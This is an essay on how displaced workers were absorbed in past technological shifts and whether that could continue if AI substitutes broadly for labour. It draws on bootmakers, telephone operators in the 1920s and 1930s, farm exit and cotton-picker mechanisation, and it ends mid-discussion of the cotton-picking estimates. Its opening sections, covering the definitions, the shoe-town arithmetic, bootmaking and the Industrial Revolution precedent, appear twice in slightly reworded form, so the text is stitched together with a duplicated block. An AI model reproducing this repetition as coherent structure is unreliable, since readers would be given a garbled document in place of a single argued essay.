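# What absorbed workers displaced by past technologies, and what still could if AI substitutes broadly

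## Displacement, absorption and broad substitution

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines or other methods that get the same work done with fewer people. Aristotle speculated that sufficiently advanced tools would end the need for human labour, and John Maynard Keynes, who popularised the term in the 1930s, thought the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Job totals have so far been consistent with Keynes's view, since more jobs have appeared than vanished over the last two hundred years, as the economic historians Schneider and Vipond note in *The Past and Future of Work* (2023). People whose work ended, or their children, moved to cities and other countries, went into growing industries or onto public payrolls, stayed longer at school, or retired earlier. Economists now disagree about whether those outlets could still absorb displaced workers if AI came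 to do most of what office workers and professionals do, and perhaps most other work too.

A displaced worker is someone whose job ends because of a machine, software or imports, rather than poor performance. An absorber is anything that gives displaced workers paid work or an accepted place outside it. Examples are a factory that is hiring, a country that lets them in and a pension. The term also covers whatever provides for young people, because a machine that ends no current job can still remove one that a school-leaver would have taken next year. Incumbents are workers who hold the job when the machine arrives, and entrants are those who start work afterwards.

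AI may so far have hurt entrants more than incumbents. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, cites Stanford research in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers, while older workers' employment held steady. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put that gap at 19 percent using a larger dataset, and still found no widespread displacement. Other researchers dispute how much of the gap AI caused.

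A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. When machines take over tasks, what happens to the job depends on which tasks remain. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. The kiosks take over scanning, the attendant has the new task of minding them, and three of the four jobs are gone.

### How a machine can end jobs and leave employment unchanged

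In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, each earns $100 a day and spends all of it in the town. Twenty are shoemakers who each make one pair of shoes a day, which sells for $100. The other 80 bake, build, cut hair and so on.

Then someone brings in a machine that lets four operators and a mechanic make the same 20 pairs. Wages are the only cost here, so the price of a pair falls to $25, and the town spends $500 a day on shoes instead of $2,000. People spend the other $1,500 on more meals, bigger houses and better haircuts, which pays the wages of 15 more cooks, builders and barbers. Five people now make shoes, 80 work where they did before, and 15 are newly hired. All 100 earn the same wage as before, and the town has the same number of shoes plus what the 15 new hires produce.

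The result holds if some details of the story change. If the owner of the machine keeps the price at $100, the $1,500 becomes profit, and the owner's spending creates the new jobs. If the lower price leads the town to buy 40 pairs a day, the shoe trade keeps ten workers and only ten have to find work elsewhere. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. They call the hiring that results from the freed money the productivity effect.

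It does require somebody to spend the $1,500 on things that people make. If the owner spends it on more machines, which other machines build, the 15 jobs might not appear. Tawil reports that pessimists about AI expect this, arguing that AI companies and the firms that adopt AI will reinvest the gains in research, data centres and further automation.

The new jobs may also go to people other than the displaced workers. A builder may well prefer a strong 18-year-old from the next village to a 50-year-old shoemaker. If newcomers take all 15 places, the town still has 100 people at work, but 15 shoemakers are out of work. Something close to this happened in British bootmaking in the nineteenth century. Vipond's study of the trade, which Schneider and Vipond summarise, found that mechanisation eliminated about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. The old bootmakers did not move into the new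 jobs.

Hand spinners fared worse. Hand spinning occupied up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, and very little work replaced it when machines took over. Schneider finds that the loss persisted at least into the 1830s.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Schneider and Vipond observe that popular books on automation tend to open with a short chapter in which a burst of British inventions ends thousands of years of poverty. Goods get cheaper, some workers lose their jobs, others find new ones, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people are better off. The chapter usually leaves out how long the adjustment took and what happened to the families and districts that lost trades such as spinning and bootmaking. Schneider and Vipond call this picture "overly optimistic" and find it in policy documents as well. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,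 judged a substantial fall in employment unlikely, partly because past technological revolutions had added jobs on net.

Even if the OECD's inference holds for total employment, bootmakers still lost their jobs. Researchers use "technological unemployment" in two senses. Some use it only when the unemployment rate of the whole economy rises. Others, including Vipond, use it whenever machines end jobs, even if other people get new ones. In British bootmaking, machines ended about 150,000 jobs, which counts as technological unemployment in the second sense, but there was very little net loss of jobs.

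Even so, Schneider and Vipond think the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850, may be the only real precedent for AI. They point to its scale and to its machines, which inventors intended to replace human abilities, whereas computers since about 1970 have mostly assisted their users. They also imagine an economist in 1750 who has excellent data and modern statistical tools but still could not have predicted the following century. They direct this thought experiment at researchers who study only the last fifty years, but it seems to me to apply equally to anyone who would predict the effects of AI directly from the years 1750 to 1850.

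## Displacement, absorption and broad substitution

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines or other new methods that need fewer people to do the same work. Aristotle speculated that sufficiently advanced tools would end the need for human labour. John Maynard Keynes, who popularised the phrase in the 1930s, thought the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Job totals so far support Keynes, since more jobs have appeared than vanished over the last two hundred years (Schneider and Vipond, *The Past and Future of Work*, 2023). People whose work ended, or their children, moved to cities and other countries, went into growing industries or public employment, stayed longer at school, or retired earlier. Economists now disagree about whether those outlets would still absorb displaced workers if AI did most office and professional work, and perhaps most other work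 too.

A displaced worker is someone whose job ends because of a machine, software or imports, rather than poor performance. An absorber is anything that gives such people paid work or an accepted place outside it, such as a factory that is hiring, a country that lets them in, or a pension. Absorbers can also take in young people who have not yet started work, because a machine that puts nobody out of work today can still remove the job a school-leaver would have taken next year. Incumbents are the workers who hold the job when the machine arrives, and entrants are those who start work afterwards.

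AI may so far have hurt entrants more than incumbents. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, cites Stanford research in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in relative terms, while older workers' employment held steady. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, using a larger dataset, estimated the gap for young workers at 19 percent but still found no widespread displacement. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected the labour market.

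A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. When machines take over tasks, the effect on a job depends on which tasks remain. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. The kiosks take over scanning, the attendant has the new task of overseeing them, and the shop has three fewer jobs.

### How a machine can end jobs and leave employment unchanged

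In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, each earns $100 a day and spends all of it in the town. Twenty are shoemakers who each make one pair of shoes a day, which sells for $100. The other 80 bake, build, cut hair and so on.

Then someone brings in a machine that lets four operators and a mechanic make the same 20 pairs. Wages are the only cost here, so the price of a pair falls to $25. The town now spends $500 a day on shoes instead of $2,000. People spend the other $1,500 on more meals, bigger houses and better haircuts, which pays for 15 more cooks, builders and barbers. All 100 people are working at the same wage as before, with five in shoes, 80 where they were before and 15 newly hired. The town has the same number of shoes plus 15 workers' worth of other things.

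The result still holds if some details of the example change. If the machine's owner keeps the price at $100, the $1,500 becomes profit, and the owner's spending creates the new jobs. If the town buys 40 pairs a day because shoes are cheaper, the shoe trade keeps ten workers and only ten have to find work elsewhere. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond, as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Economists call the hiring that results from the freed money the productivity effect.

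The 15 jobs depend on somebody spending the $1,500 on things that people make. If the owner spends it on more machines, which other machines build, the jobs may not appear. Tawil reports that pessimists about AI expect this, arguing that AI companies and the firms that adopt AI will reinvest much of the gain in research, data centres and further automation.

The arithmetic also doesn't show who gets the new jobs. A builder may well prefer a strong 18-year-old from the next village to a 50-year-old shoemaker. If newcomers take all 15 places, the town still has 100 people at work, but 15 shoemakers have no job. Something close to this happened in British bootmaking in the nineteenth century. Vipond's study of the trade, summarised by Schneider and Vipond, found that about 150,000 jobs were lost as machines came in and about 142,000 were created. The industry replaced nearly 95 percent of the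 lost jobs, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new ones.

Hand spinners fared worse. Up to a tenth of the British population spun by hand in 1770, and very little replaced that work when machines ended it. Schneider finds that the loss persisted at least into the 1830s.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Schneider and Vipond observe that popular books on automation tend to include a short chapter in which a burst of British inventions ends thousands of years of poverty. Goods get cheaper, some workers lose their jobs, others find new ones, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people are better off. The chapter usually leaves out how the adjustment went and what became of the families and districts that lost their trade, such as those of spinners and bootmakers. Schneider and Vipond call this picture "overly optimistic" and find it in policy documents too.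 In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, judged a substantial fall in employment unlikely, partly because past technological revolutions had added jobs on net.

The OECD's inference may hold for the economy as a whole and still not help a bootmaker who lost his job. Researchers use "technological unemployment" in two ways. Some use it only when the unemployment rate of the whole economy changes. Others, including Vipond, use it whenever machines end jobs, even if other people get new ones. British bootmaking had almost no technological unemployment by the first definition, but about 150,000 cases by Vipond's.

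Even so, Schneider and Vipond think the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850, may be the only real precedent for AI. They point to its scale and to its machines, which inventors designed to replace human abilities, whereas computers since about 1970 have mostly assisted their users. They also argue that an economist in 1750, even with excellent data and modern statistical tools, could not have predicted the following century. They direct this argument at researchers who study only the last fifty years, but it applies equally to anyone who infers the effects of AI directly from the years 1750 to 1850.

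Only a handful of studies estimate job loss in the period, and some historians, including Joel Mokyr, doubt that it was large or lasting. Past episodes are therefore a poor guide to how many people AI will put out of work. They are more useful for identifying the conditions that allowed displaced workers to be absorbed, such as buyers who wanted much more cloth or a government with money to spend, and then asking whether AI would remove those conditions.

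### Two situations: cognitive-only and full substitution

The machines of 1750 to 1850 took over work that needed strength or dexterity. Spinning machines replaced spinners' hands, and steam engines replaced muscles and draught animals. People still did the reading, reckoning, judging and persuading, and looked after the machines. When farm employment shrank over the following century and more, workers could move into factories and later offices. Each wave of technology took over one kind of task and left others for people to do. Many writers expect AI to be different because it affects nearly every industry at once. Tawil and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also argue that earlier machines improved over decades and left people an obvious job beside them, such as loading the raw material, while AI systems have been overcoming their weaknesses within a few years.

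Two versions of broad substitution need separate treatment. In cognitive-only substitution, AI takes only a few years to become cheaper than people at most cognitive tasks, while physical work still needs people. In full substitution, AI and robots together can do nearly every task, including physical ones.

Cognitive work here means management, professional, sales and office occupations. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, count 62.4 percent of US employment in this group in 2025. The category includes nurses and schoolteachers, much of whose day is physical or face to face, so its jobs are not all equally open to AI. If employers shed half of these jobs and no new kinds of work arose, the remaining occupations, from construction and repair to food service and home care, would have to grow by more than four fifths to employ everyone displaced.

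Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled roughly the cognitive-only case up to 2030. In their model, AI either automates a cognitive task or helps a worker do it faster. Because tasks are complements, cheaper cognitive work raises demand for physical work, and physical workers' wages rise. Displaced cognitive workers then have to look for physical jobs, where their search is much less effective than in their own field. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between cognitive and physical work.

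They ran three scenarios and attached no probabilities to them. In the mildest, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent below where they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs 34 percent above. The two simplifications that matter most here both make the outcome look better. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, and the unemployed do not reduce other people's sales by spending less.

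The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Full substitution would remove the basis for that 34 percent gain, which comes from the scarcity of people who can do work that machines cannot.

### Two questions for every absorber

Does whatever absorbs displaced workers need something that people still do better or more cheaply than machines? If not, who pays, and why would they keep paying?

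In the town example, a builder hires a displaced shoemaker because the work brings in more than the wage. That remains true if AI replaces only cognitive work, at least for building. Once a robot can lay bricks for less than a shoemaker can live on, the builder no longer has a reason to hire the shoemaker, with two possible exceptions. The customer may want a human. Or robots may be scarce enough that it is more profitable to keep them on other work. People could then still find work through comparative advantage, which means doing the task at which their disadvantage is smallest, though the wage might not be enough to live on.

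Suppose the town council taxes the machine's owner $1,500 a day and pays the 15 shoemakers to look after the parks. This can work even if a robot would rake the leaves better, but it lasts only as long as the owner consents or voters can make the owner pay. Pensions also depend on payers who consent or can be made to pay. Payers often have reasons of their own to consent. A worker may accept taxes for pensions because she expects to draw one, and an employer may support schools because it needs staff who can read. Both reasons get weaker as employers need fewer people.

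Total income could still grow if AI substitutes broadly for workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. On those figures, workers' total pay would be about the same as without AI and capital income some 80 percent higher, so almost all of the gain would go to owners of capital. Whether any of it reached displaced workers would depend on politics, and Korinek and colleagues suggest that the ways people receive income may have to change.

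### Where economists stand in 2026

One group expects workers to adjust much as they did before. Some of its members think AI will spread slowly. Tawil calls them "the patient" and names the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect the large effects to take decades, and the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that extraordinary productivity gains will come soon. Acemoglu still sees harm in past technological change. He and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016 to new technology. Others in the group, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect fast progress and a great many new jobs. The patient view's claim that models cannot do serious professional work now looks weak. On a test of tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated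 GPT-5.4, from March 2026, as good as or better than the human 83 percent of the time. The claim that firms reorganise slowly is stronger, since factories needed more than forty years to exploit electricity fully.

The second position is that the transition will be painful. The economists David Autor of MIT and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford think new work could outweigh the work lost if firms and governments steer AI towards helping workers. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) sketches two futures. In one, the main difficulty is moving people from old work to new while the skills employers want, and the wages they pay for them, keep changing. On this view jobs return, but displaced workers face the same problem the bootmakers did.

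Others foresee an economy in which most people no longer live on wages. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic, has written that if efforts to build human-level AI succeed, labour may become "optional for the economy". Daniel Susskind fears there may not be enough demand for everyone who wants a job. Amodei thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and doubts that new jobs would fully make up for the losses. His company sells AI and Andreessen's invests in it, so neither is a disinterested forecaster.

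Members of all three groups signed a short statement in July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, including those of sixteen Nobel laureates. Acemoglu and Korinek both signed. The statement warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) counted nearly 2,000 names within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. A statement that people with such different views can sign does not commit them to much. The economist Noah Smith, whom a friend had asked to sign, quoted it in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, and in the rest of the essay's title he calls that reasoning the politician's fallacy.

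Economists' disagreements are clearer in their forecasts. The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists in June 2026, and according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three a gain. Many workers could still be displaced without a net loss of jobs. In March, Karger and colleagues published economists' forecasts of the share of US adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, which the trade magazine HCAMag reproduced. The forecast is 59.2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 55.0 percent if it progresses rapidly. The difference is modest for a technology that might do most cognitive work, but the range under rapid progress is wide, with a lower end of 45.5 percent.

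## Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940: who found other work

In 1920 about one in fifty American women with a job was a telephone operator. Operators at the local exchange connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years telephone companies automated most of this work, one city at a time. Because similar cities made the change years apart, economists can compare those that had automated with those that had not.

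AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its staff. For these jobs it hired young, white, American-born women almost exclusively, and looked for a pleasing voice, legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and patience with irritable customers. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so an exchange with 100 operators might employ some 400 women over a decade. For each operator who lost her job to automation, there were therefore several schoolgirls who would have held it later. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

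### One city at a time

Manual switching grew more expensive as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call every existing one and a call in a big city might pass through several operators. Inventors had built a mechanical switch in the early 1890s. When a caller turned a dial, electrical pulses moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. AT&T waited until the equipment improved and operators cost more, and its engineers began recommending dial service for large cities in 1917. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the cutover to dial took only a few minutes. Afterwards subscribers dialled their own local calls, and a smaller staff of older, more experienced operators handled long distance, enquiries and emergencies.

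Feigenbaum and Gross determined when cities switched to dial service by combining an AT&T list with local newspaper reports, reviewing more than 26,000 pages. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its manual exchange until March 1939.

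Feigenbaum and Gross use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change between 1920 and 1930 in the share of Lawrence's young women who had jobs and subtracts the change over the same years in towns like Lowell. This removes anything that affected both places alike, such as the spread of high schools. The difference that remains is the effect of the dial, provided employment in the towns would otherwise have moved in parallel. It might not have if AT&T automated where workers were scarce, because young women there would have found other jobs easily anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross checked for this and found that city size explained far more of the timing of the switch to dial than anything else they measured. Employment had also been moving similarly in towns about to switch and towns that were not, and the results held when they controlled for expected local job growth.

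### What the next young women did instead

After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. Those jobs had made up nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in these towns.

The share of these young women in work did not fall, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points on a base of about 40 percent. They also did not stay in school longer or marry earlier. But the employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs equalled 0.66 percent of the group, so the estimate alone cannot quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work. The researchers also count as working anyone in the labour force who gave an occupation, which may include some women who were looking for a job at the time of the census.

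The occupational figures are more convincing, because the gains in other work add up to about as much as the loss.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
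| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

*Change after a cutover in each occupation's share of working young women, in percentage points, from Feigenbaum and Gross. The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are too small to distinguish from zero.*

Some of these shares had to rise, since shares add up to 100. But secretarial work and restaurants gained far more than the 0.18 and 0.06 points they would have gained if the missing operators had spread across occupations in proportion to each occupation's size. Women in their early twenties more often went into secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard. Teenagers went mostly into restaurants, which paid less, and teenagers' occupations as a whole paid about 2 percent less after a cutover.

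Savings from dial telephones cannot explain much of the hiring in offices and restaurants. In the town with the shoe machine, cheaper shoes left people with money to spend on other things, but telephone companies usually raised their rates at a cutover, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The young women do not seem to have pushed other people out either, since their share of secretarial and restaurant jobs did not go up. They may have accepted lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this, but the census did not record wages until 1940, and their estimates cannot exclude a change of 10 percent in either direction.

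Feigenbaum and Gross favour reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, automation makes some workers easier or cheaper to hire, and employers then look for uses for them. A doctor who wanted a stenographer to take notes might have lost every candidate to the telephone company, but could hire one once the company stopped recruiting. Clerical work was an old occupation, as Feigenbaum and Gross point out, but most of the growth in secretarial jobs after a cutover came in industries that had not previously employed a secretary in that town. Many new job titles, such as "medical stenographer", start as specialised versions of old ones.

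This explanation is plausible for the typists but less well supported for the waitresses, whose jobs did not spread to new industries as typing did. The researchers also reached it partly by ruling out alternatives. And offices were expanding regardless of the dial. About a fifth of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950. Cutovers did reduce young women's employment where local demand was weak, in the towns that the first years of the Depression hit hardest, and the effect grew with the severity of the slump. Towns that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also did worse.

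### What happened to the operators themselves

Historians who follow people from one census to the next usually study men, because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay from *The Great Gatsby*, born in Kentucky in 1902, who could be listed under that name in 1920 and as Daisy Buchanan by 1930. They worked around the problem with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. If someone had attached both of Daisy's census entries to her page, the researchers could follow her.

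They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, about one in six of those they looked for. They compared each operator with working women of similar age, race and family situation from the same neighbourhood, and compared operators in towns that switched with those in towns that did not.

Ten years later, operators from the towns that switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 fared worst. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs their age group lost. Among women of all ages who were still working, former operators from the switched towns were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less. Very few had moved to private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large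 firms, although the number of operators in such jobs nationally grew from about 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940.

These averages cover a group in which most women left paid work within ten years anyway, so the loss to a woman who had planned a career was larger than 5 or 7 percent suggests.

Women who never had children are probably scarce in the linked sample, because family trees come mostly from descendants. These women were the most likely to have kept the job for life, so if they are missing, the true losses may be bigger. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace, but they could do this only for traits recorded in the first census. The chance of tracing a woman did not depend on whether her town switched, so the comparison between towns is more reliable than conclusions about all operators. The census was taken only every ten years, so it also misses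 whatever happened in between.

For a 1933 report by Ethel Best, the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, some of them at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs and seven on private switchboards. The other 27 had neither been rehired nor found other work. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

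### Leaving the farm

The move out of farming, which involved far more people and lasted for generations, shows a similar difference between incumbents and entrants. The difference may therefore not be peculiar to telephone operating, a job that young women did for a few years before marriage.

A country's farm workforce can shrink because farmers leave, or because farmers retire and fewer young people replace them. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, separated these two causes for men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries by following each birth cohort (the men born in the same year) through successive censuses. The share of men in farming fell by 2.1 percent a year on average, fast enough to halve in about 33 years. Men leaving farming during their working lives account for 44 percent of that decline (0.9 points a year), and the other 56 percent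 comes from younger cohorts being less likely to start out in farming.

When Porzio and colleagues account for older people finding it harder to change sector, the contribution of cohorts drops from 56 to 38 percent. The lower figure is the right one for their question, which is how much new generations differed in what they could do. The 56 percent is more useful for asking whether displaced workers moved, because a farmer who was too old to change trades still did not move.

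In Brazil, large numbers of men left farming in mid-career, while in Indonesia men of any given generation mostly stayed in it, and farming shrank as they died or retired. So established workers can move to other work, at least where something attracts them to it.

Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, reached a similar result with data on 47 countries and all the main sectors. More than half of the movement of labor between sectors came from later cohorts working in different sectors than earlier ones. Half of the moves people made during their careers came by age 30, and most by 40. Decades after the operators were displaced, American towns that lost factories to imports also regained jobs largely by employing people who had never held the factory jobs.

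Researchers disagree about why it is mostly young people who change industries. Porzio and colleagues stress schooling. In their data, an extra year of schooling in a cohort is associated with about 10 percent less farm employment, and in Mozambique the cohorts whose schooling stalled during the independence war were more likely to farm as adults than the trend would predict. Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, which includes a later version of the work with Hobijn and Schoellman, emphasises the cost of switching. Retraining is expensive, so young people who expect wages to rise in a growing industry start their careers there. In that model, switching costs speed up the shift between industries, because new workers avoid industries they would later have to leave.

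Under either explanation, new workers must have some advantage over existing ones. It may be an education that suits the growing occupations, or the chance to choose an occupation later, when it is clearer which ones are growing. For example, a girl leaving school in 1925 could see that offices were hiring typists.

### When the neighbouring jobs face the same machine

The young women who would have become operators found other work because nearby jobs required much the same speaking, handwriting and arithmetic skills, because those jobs were growing in number, and because a dial switch could only connect telephone calls. If the switch had also typed letters and taken dictation, the typing jobs that absorbed a third of these women would have disappeared too.

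G. van Vugt's 2026 essay *The Final Frontiers* tries to measure how many neighbouring jobs AI does not take over. HCL Review's *When the Escape Routes Close* describes it in detail. Van Vugt estimated what share of human workers AI could match, at the same cost or less, on each of the 87 skills that the US Department of Labor uses to describe occupations. By these estimates, AI matched the median worker on 16 percent of the skills in 2020 and on 62 percent by the end of 2025. It matched 83 percent of workers at written expression, 79 percent at programming and 68 percent at social perceptiveness, but only 6 percent at finger dexterity. Its scores for stamina and strength were similarly low.

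Van Vugt concludes that a displaced paralegal cannot move into marketing, because marketing needs the same writing and AI has made writing cheap there too. The telephone evidence strengthens this argument in one respect. In Best's survey, only eight of 78 operators had clerical jobs a year later, although HCL Review repeats the familiar story that the operators became clerks and receptionists. Most of the women absorbed into other jobs had never worked a switchboard. If displaced workers struggled even while other offices were hiring, they would probably struggle more once that hiring stopped.

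The scores are uncertain. Van Vugt derived them from AI benchmarks and had two AI models check them, but didn't use any employer's hiring decisions. The skill counts also don't show which skills are essential to a job. Baristas score 88 percent "complete", although the job still needs a person to make the coffee. Cheaper writing need not mean fewer writers if customers want much more of it.

If AI replaced only cognitive work, typing jobs would mostly disappear but restaurant jobs would remain. Restaurants took in more of the would-be operators than offices did, so the telephone case gives some support to the idea that entrants could find physical and personal work. It is much less reassuring about scale, because restaurant jobs for young women had to grow by only about a fifth and secretarial jobs by less than a twentieth, whereas the loss of half of today's cognitive jobs would require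 other work to grow by four-fifths.

The gradual, city-by-city spread of dial service also helped displaced operators. It reached 60 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1940 and the last of them only in 1978. Nationally, the number of telephone company operators kept rising through the 1920s, from 135,000 to 182,000, because the network was growing. A displaced woman could sometimes transfer to a city that still had a manual exchange, whereas AI reaches every city at once. Feigenbaum and Gross thought in 2024 that most modern automation would come more slowly than a city's switch to dial and give young people longer to adapt. That is less reassuring if AI takes over most cognitive tasks within a few years.

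Entrants would still have an advantage over incumbents, since an 18-year-old can train as an electrician more easily than a 50-year-old accountant can. The studies compared in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* disagree about whether employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs is falling. Even if it is, that alone would not show that entrants had lost their advantage, because young women's employment held up when young operators' jobs vanished. But entrants would have to guess which work will still need people decades later. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) warns against assuming that AI will only improve at what it already does, and gives physical work as an example of a skill it may yet acquire. Someone who chose a trade because it seemed safe from AI could face competition from it at 35, by then as an incumbent.

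Full substitution would close the route into restaurants as well, except where diners would pay extra for a human waitress.

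## Migration: cotton pickers, emigrants and factory towns

Migration absorbs displaced workers when they move from a place that no longer needs their work to one that does, as a few telephone operators did by transferring to other cities. In the much-studied case of the American cotton harvest, millions of people, many of them Black, stopped picking cotton in the two decades after the Second World War, and growers turned to machines. Economists disagree about whether the machines drove the pickers out or better jobs had already drawn them away.

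If the cotton pickers left for better jobs, the machines replaced workers who had already chosen to go. If the machines drove them out, many had to leave before they had anywhere good to go, and their experience is a better guide to what displaced workers can expect.

### Push and pull in the cotton fields

The farm-equipment company International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in 1948. In 1949, harvesting a pound of cotton by machine cost about half as much as by hand on the big, flat, irrigated fields of the West, and growers there bought machines at once. In the Mississippi Delta the saving was about a fifth, and growers mechanised steadily through the 1950s. In the Southeast hand-picking was still slightly cheaper, and most growers there kept their hand-pickers until about 1960.

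People who were there gave conflicting accounts of whether machines displaced workers. Mae Bertha Carter, who left a cotton farm when the machines arrived, recalled it as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Delta planters told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Some growers in South Carolina bought machines in 1950 in case workers ran short, then kept picking by hand.

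Changes in pickers' pay help to show whether machines pushed them out or factory jobs pulled them away. Suppose 100 people pick cotton for $4 a day. If a factory in the city offers $6, 30 of them may leave, and farmers then have to pay the other 70 more to keep them. If instead a machine becomes cheaper than some of the pickers, farmers hire 30 fewer people, and those who still want the work have to accept less. Either way 70 pickers remain, but their pay rises if the supply of labour fell (pull) and falls if the demand for it fell (push).

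Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, studied the 12 main states that used this type of machine. Between 1949 and 1964, the pay for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31 percent after inflation, about twice as much as the price of cotton. Demand for pickers must therefore have fallen more than supply. Many pickers could still have left for better jobs, so Grove and Heinicke estimated two equations to measure both effects. One predicts demand for hand-picking from the pay, the cost of using a machine, the price of cotton, the yield per acre and government limits on planting. The other predicts the supply of hand-picking labor from the pay, the yield, other farm work and wages outside farming, averaged between the picker's own state and the state to which most of its migrants went.

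The two equations together give the separate effect of each change. Machine costs fell by 4.1 percent a year, and each 1 percent fall reduced farmers' demand for hand-picking by about 1.6 percent, so demand fell by 6.6 percent a year. This lowered pay, which made hand-picking a little more attractive to farmers, so the amount of hand-picked cotton fell by only 5.7 percent a year, or 47 percent of the actual decline. By the same calculation, outside wages account for only 4 percent, but the results change a good deal with the choice of equations.

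| Version of the estimate | Cheaper machines | Higher wages elsewhere | Lower cotton prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equations, yields affect farmers and workers | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Two equations, yields affect workers only | 10 | 26 | 4 |
| One combined equation | 56 | −7 | 9 |
| One combined equation, allowing for unusual years | 65 | −4 | 17 |

*Percentage of the yearly fall in hand-picked cotton that each cause explains, from Grove and Heinicke. A negative figure means that the cause worked against the fall. Rows do not add up to 100, partly because rising yields increased the need for pickers.*

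Grove and Heinicke reject the second version. A heavier crop makes farmers want more pickers, and yields were rising as machines got cheaper, so an equation that leaves out yields understates the machines' effect. The other versions have problems too. The negative figures would mean that better factory pay kept people in the cotton fields, which is hard to believe. Grove and Heinicke explain these figures by noting that high-yield states such as California also had high factory wages, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In the first version, cheaper machines alone would have cut pay by 30 percent a year, but it fell by only about 3 percent. That gap looks too big for the other causes to explain. Grove and Heinicke reasonably conclude that machines account for half or more of the decline and outside wages for at most 26 percent, but the fall in pay is firmer evidence than any of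 the percentages.

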